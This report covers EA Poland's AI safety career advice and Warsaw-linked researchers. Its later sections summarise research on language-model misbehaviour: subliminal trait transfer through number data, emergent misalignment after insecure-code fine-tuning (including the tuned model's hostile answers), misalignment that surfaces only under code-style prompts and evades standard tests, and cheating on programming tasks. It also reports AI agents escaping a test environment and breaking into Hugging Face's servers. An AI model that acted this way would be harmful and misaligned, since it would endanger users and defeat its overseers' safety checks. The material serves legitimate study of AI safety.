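Szulc reported that Kryś ran 15 of these calls in 2025, although the group only began to promote them properly in October. The summary at the top of the same post lists eight advisees. Szulc may have counted only people who came after October, or he may not have updated the summary, which also lists 25 general career calls where the main text has 34.

Dobra Kariera ("good career"), EA Poland's broader advice service, runs those general calls. Its volunteer advisers take an eight-hour training course. The two services held 49 calls in 2025, short of their goal of 70 to 90. For 2026, Szulc wanted 120 to 180 general calls. The provisional target was for about 10% of these to lead to a Significant Action, EA Poland's term for a major outcome such as a job, grant or internship in a priority field, or the choice of a relevant degree. About 20% were to lead to a Catalytic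 Action, an intermediate step such as attending a conference or joining a training programme.

At those rates, 15 calls would produce one or two Significant Actions and three Catalytic ones, too few to test the targets. If the true rate of Significant Actions were 10%, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 15 calls. If two occurred, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 40%. Szulc acknowledged that the targets came from a small sample and said he would check them as more data came in.

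More follow-up calls would not solve every problem. Because the calls are optional, people who gave up may be less likely to book one. A call may also come too early, since one member of the Polish community took about two and a half years to get from a first online contact to a job in the EA movement. People who apply for advice on AI safety careers are already interested, so some would have found a programme or job anyway.

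Szulc's account of Martyna, who used the general service, is useful because Martyna had never heard of EA before. She had written a master's thesis on semiconductors and speaks Chinese. After seeing EA Poland's advertisements, she read its Polish edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide and became interested in AI governance. A call encouraged her to explore it further, and she applied for an AI safety course. EA Poland probably changed her direction, but applying for a course is only an early step towards a job.

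In spring 2026 AI Safety Poland planned to have at least two advisers, so that each could specialise, and to collect feedback automatically. It does not seem to have published any outcomes since.

### Training abroad and online

Training people to do research requires experienced teachers, time and usually somewhere for them to live. Half an hour of advice cannot replace this, so AI Safety Poland relies on other organisations' programmes, nearly all of them online or abroad.

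The usual starting point is a reading course, such as those BlueDot Impact runs online. ML4Good (2026) mentions a BlueDot course, university group events or extensive reading as suitable preparation for its bootcamps. Each bootcamp lasts eight days and takes about 20 people. Teaching, accommodation and meals are free, but participants normally pay for their travel. One track is for people with some technical background, and the other is for those interested in policy, strategy, operations, media or field-building.

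ML4Good scheduled four European bootcamps for September and October 2026, one in Britain and three in France. Together they had about 80 places for the whole continent, so Warsaw could expect only a few. Szulc had been considering an edition in Poland.

ARENA is more technical. Its participants learn by programming, as people did at the GPT-2 workshop in Warsaw. EA Poland counts a place on ARENA or ML4Good as a Catalytic Action.

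MATS expects much more of its applicants. Korbak, one of its mentors, looked for people with a strong background in AI research or software engineering, and was happy to take doctoral students who would use the work in their theses. The MATS page *Tomek Korbak* describes weekly meetings with the mentor and daily contact on Slack. Participants also share an office and housing during the research phase. Few people could go straight from an eight-day bootcamp to a programme like this without prior research or engineering experience.

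Some AI safety work takes place in Warsaw. In March 2026 NASK announced SAFEAI, a project led by Sebastian Cygert, head of its Department of AI Safety and Transparency. According to NASK's *Safe AI* (2026), the team is developing guard models that block harmful output, ways to detect whether a model's training data included particular material, and tests that a model cannot pass just by having seen the answers in training. Members of the team take part in two mentoring programmes, the Astra Fellowship and MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers).

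NASK does not name those members, but Jan Dubiński, a NASK researcher, has taken part in both programmes. Dubiński, who is also a doctoral student at Warsaw University of Technology, did MARS at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and then joined Astra to work with Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. His example shows that someone can take part in a foreign programme and keep a position in Warsaw.

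### Patryk Wielopolski's route to MATS

Wielopolski is the only user of the AI safety service whose progress EA Poland has described in detail. He was reading about AI safety on his own when he found the group's website and booked a call with Kryś. He already understood some of the field, and Szulc says Kryś helped him see what he knew, what he didn't and what might interest him. He learned about ML4Good through the call and then attended it. He also became a co-organiser of AI Safety Poland and later a research manager at MATS in London.

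EA Poland claims credit for telling Wielopolski about ML4Good, but not for his job at MATS. Szulc wrote explicitly that Wielopolski's further development in the field was not attributable to AI Safety Poland. Both seem right not to claim more. According to MATS's *Patryk Wielopolski*, he had spent six years at the software company DataWalk, where he built up its AI research and led a team of engineers. That experience was probably better preparation than a call and a bootcamp for his work at MATS, where he supports participants' technical and professional development. He was also on a career break when he joined AI Safety Poland, so he had time to look for something new.

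The call may still have saved him months of searching, and AI Safety Poland clearly gained from it, because he went on to run many of its events. But the service's success rate depends heavily on which outcomes are attributed to its calls. If his call was one of the 15, counting the MATS job alone would give the service a Significant Action rate of almost 7%. Without the job, his case supports only a Catalytic Action. ML4Good also lists MATS among the places where its alumni have found work, so more than one organisation could count the same career as a success.

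### Researchers who support the groups

Most of the Polish researchers who appear at AI Safety Poland's events were already in the field. They give talks and advise the group, and there is no sign that the group helped them enter the field.

Kryś was a MATS fellow before he began advising others. His connection with Warsaw seems to come mainly from AI Safety Poland. At the Wrocław meetup he spoke about compute governance, which means controlling AI development through the chips it requires. Filip Sondej, an independent researcher who works on unlearning, has offered to mentor promising people in Poland, though he has no documented tie to Warsaw. He lives on a grant from Coefficient Giving. That makes him a useful mentor, because Szulc thinks the AI safety job market is so crowded that the service may need to help talented people apply for their own funding.

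Bartosz Cywiński is a doctoral student at Warsaw University of Technology who studies interpretability. He started at MATS in June 2025, with Arthur Conmy and Sam Marks as mentors, four months before AI Safety Poland's online talks began. He was already doing this kind of research when he arrived, having released a paper on extracting hidden knowledge from language models in May.

Anna Sztyber-Betley also works at Warsaw University of Technology and collaborates with Truthful AI. She co-authored a *Nature* paper on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told GPT-4.1 that it liked a particular animal, such as owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. The second copy named the favourite animal in more than 60% of cases, compared with 12% when the first model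 had no favourite, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *Another article by Sztyber Betley, PhD, in Nature*. The effect occurred mainly when both models were the same. Since companies increasingly train models on text from other models, a trait could spread this way even if someone had inspected the data.

Jan Betley works at Truthful AI. His documented ties to Warsaw are appearances at the University of Warsaw and work with researchers in the city.

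### The emergent misalignment experiment

Betley, Sztyber-Betley and their colleagues published their best-known result in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper that later appeared in *Nature*. They found the effect by accident. For an earlier project, they had trained models to write insecure code and tested whether the models could report doing so. The models could, but they also rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the researchers decided to investigate.

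For the main experiment, they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, the user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without warning the user. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none, according to Science in Poland's *Narrow AI tuning can trigger harmful behavior, Warsaw study finds*. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

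In Science in Poland's *Advanced AI models can develop hidden 'toxic' behaviour, researcher warns*, Sztyber-Betley recalls that the model proposed enslaving humanity and chose Hitler and Stalin as dinner guests. When asked how to relieve boredom, it suggested taking expired medicines.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One used the same requests but secure code. The other used equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned, so the insecure code was not enough by itself. The researchers suggested that the model had learned something like malicious intent from the original dataset, because it gave users flawed code they had not asked for.

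OpenAI soon reproduced the effect with other training data and methods. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour, and reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment. Anthropic later saw similar misalignment in its training environment after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. Sztyber-Betley called this the most disturbing result she had seen, because her team's experiments had been somewhat artificial.

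In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. In another test, they trained a misaligned model on 10,000 harmless examples, after which the rate with the code-like format was only 0.41%. The further training therefore removed most of the misalignment, but an ordinary safety test would have missed what was left.

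The same paper revised one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included a similar teaching context. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%. The original control result therefore largely holds for GPT-4o, the model in the main experiment, but not for GPT-4.1. Two of the paper's five authors, Dubiński and Sztyber-Betley, have posts in Warsaw.

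Other researchers have questioned how stable the effect is and how to measure it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after very little good training, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned.

Most studies have used the original paper's scoring method, in which another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the resulting rate depends on the questions, the judge and these cut-offs. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy,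 and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. The original 20% is best read as a rate on a small set of questions, not as the share of all conversations in which the model would turn hostile. The basic finding that narrow training can cause harm far outside its subject has held up across many models and datasets, but researchers still disagree about why.

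### Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, the University of Warsaw graduate who spoke to AI Safety Poland about monitoring models' reasoning, lost his job at OpenAI in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

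METR published its report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the violations or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

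Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that their dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking openly and give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside auditors. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

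The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still pass on something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which rule Korbak broke or what he told METR, so outsiders can't decide between the accounts. According to Rzeczpospolita's *OpenAI wyrzuca Polaka dbającego o bezpieczeństwo. Chodzi o bunt agentów AI* (2026), the researchers also say that staff had to improvise safety procedures because nothing like the Hugging Face incident had happened before. If so, an honest misunderstanding about what Korbak could share is also possible.

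The newspaper treated his departure as a loss to OpenAI's group of prominent Poles, which still includes Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki. Zaremba became the company's head of AI resilience in March 2026. In September Pachocki, its chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", warning that AI laboratories were losing control of their models' reasoning and calling for a slowdown. The Warsaw groups make a similar argument, but there is no record that they influenced Pachocki or helped either man's career.
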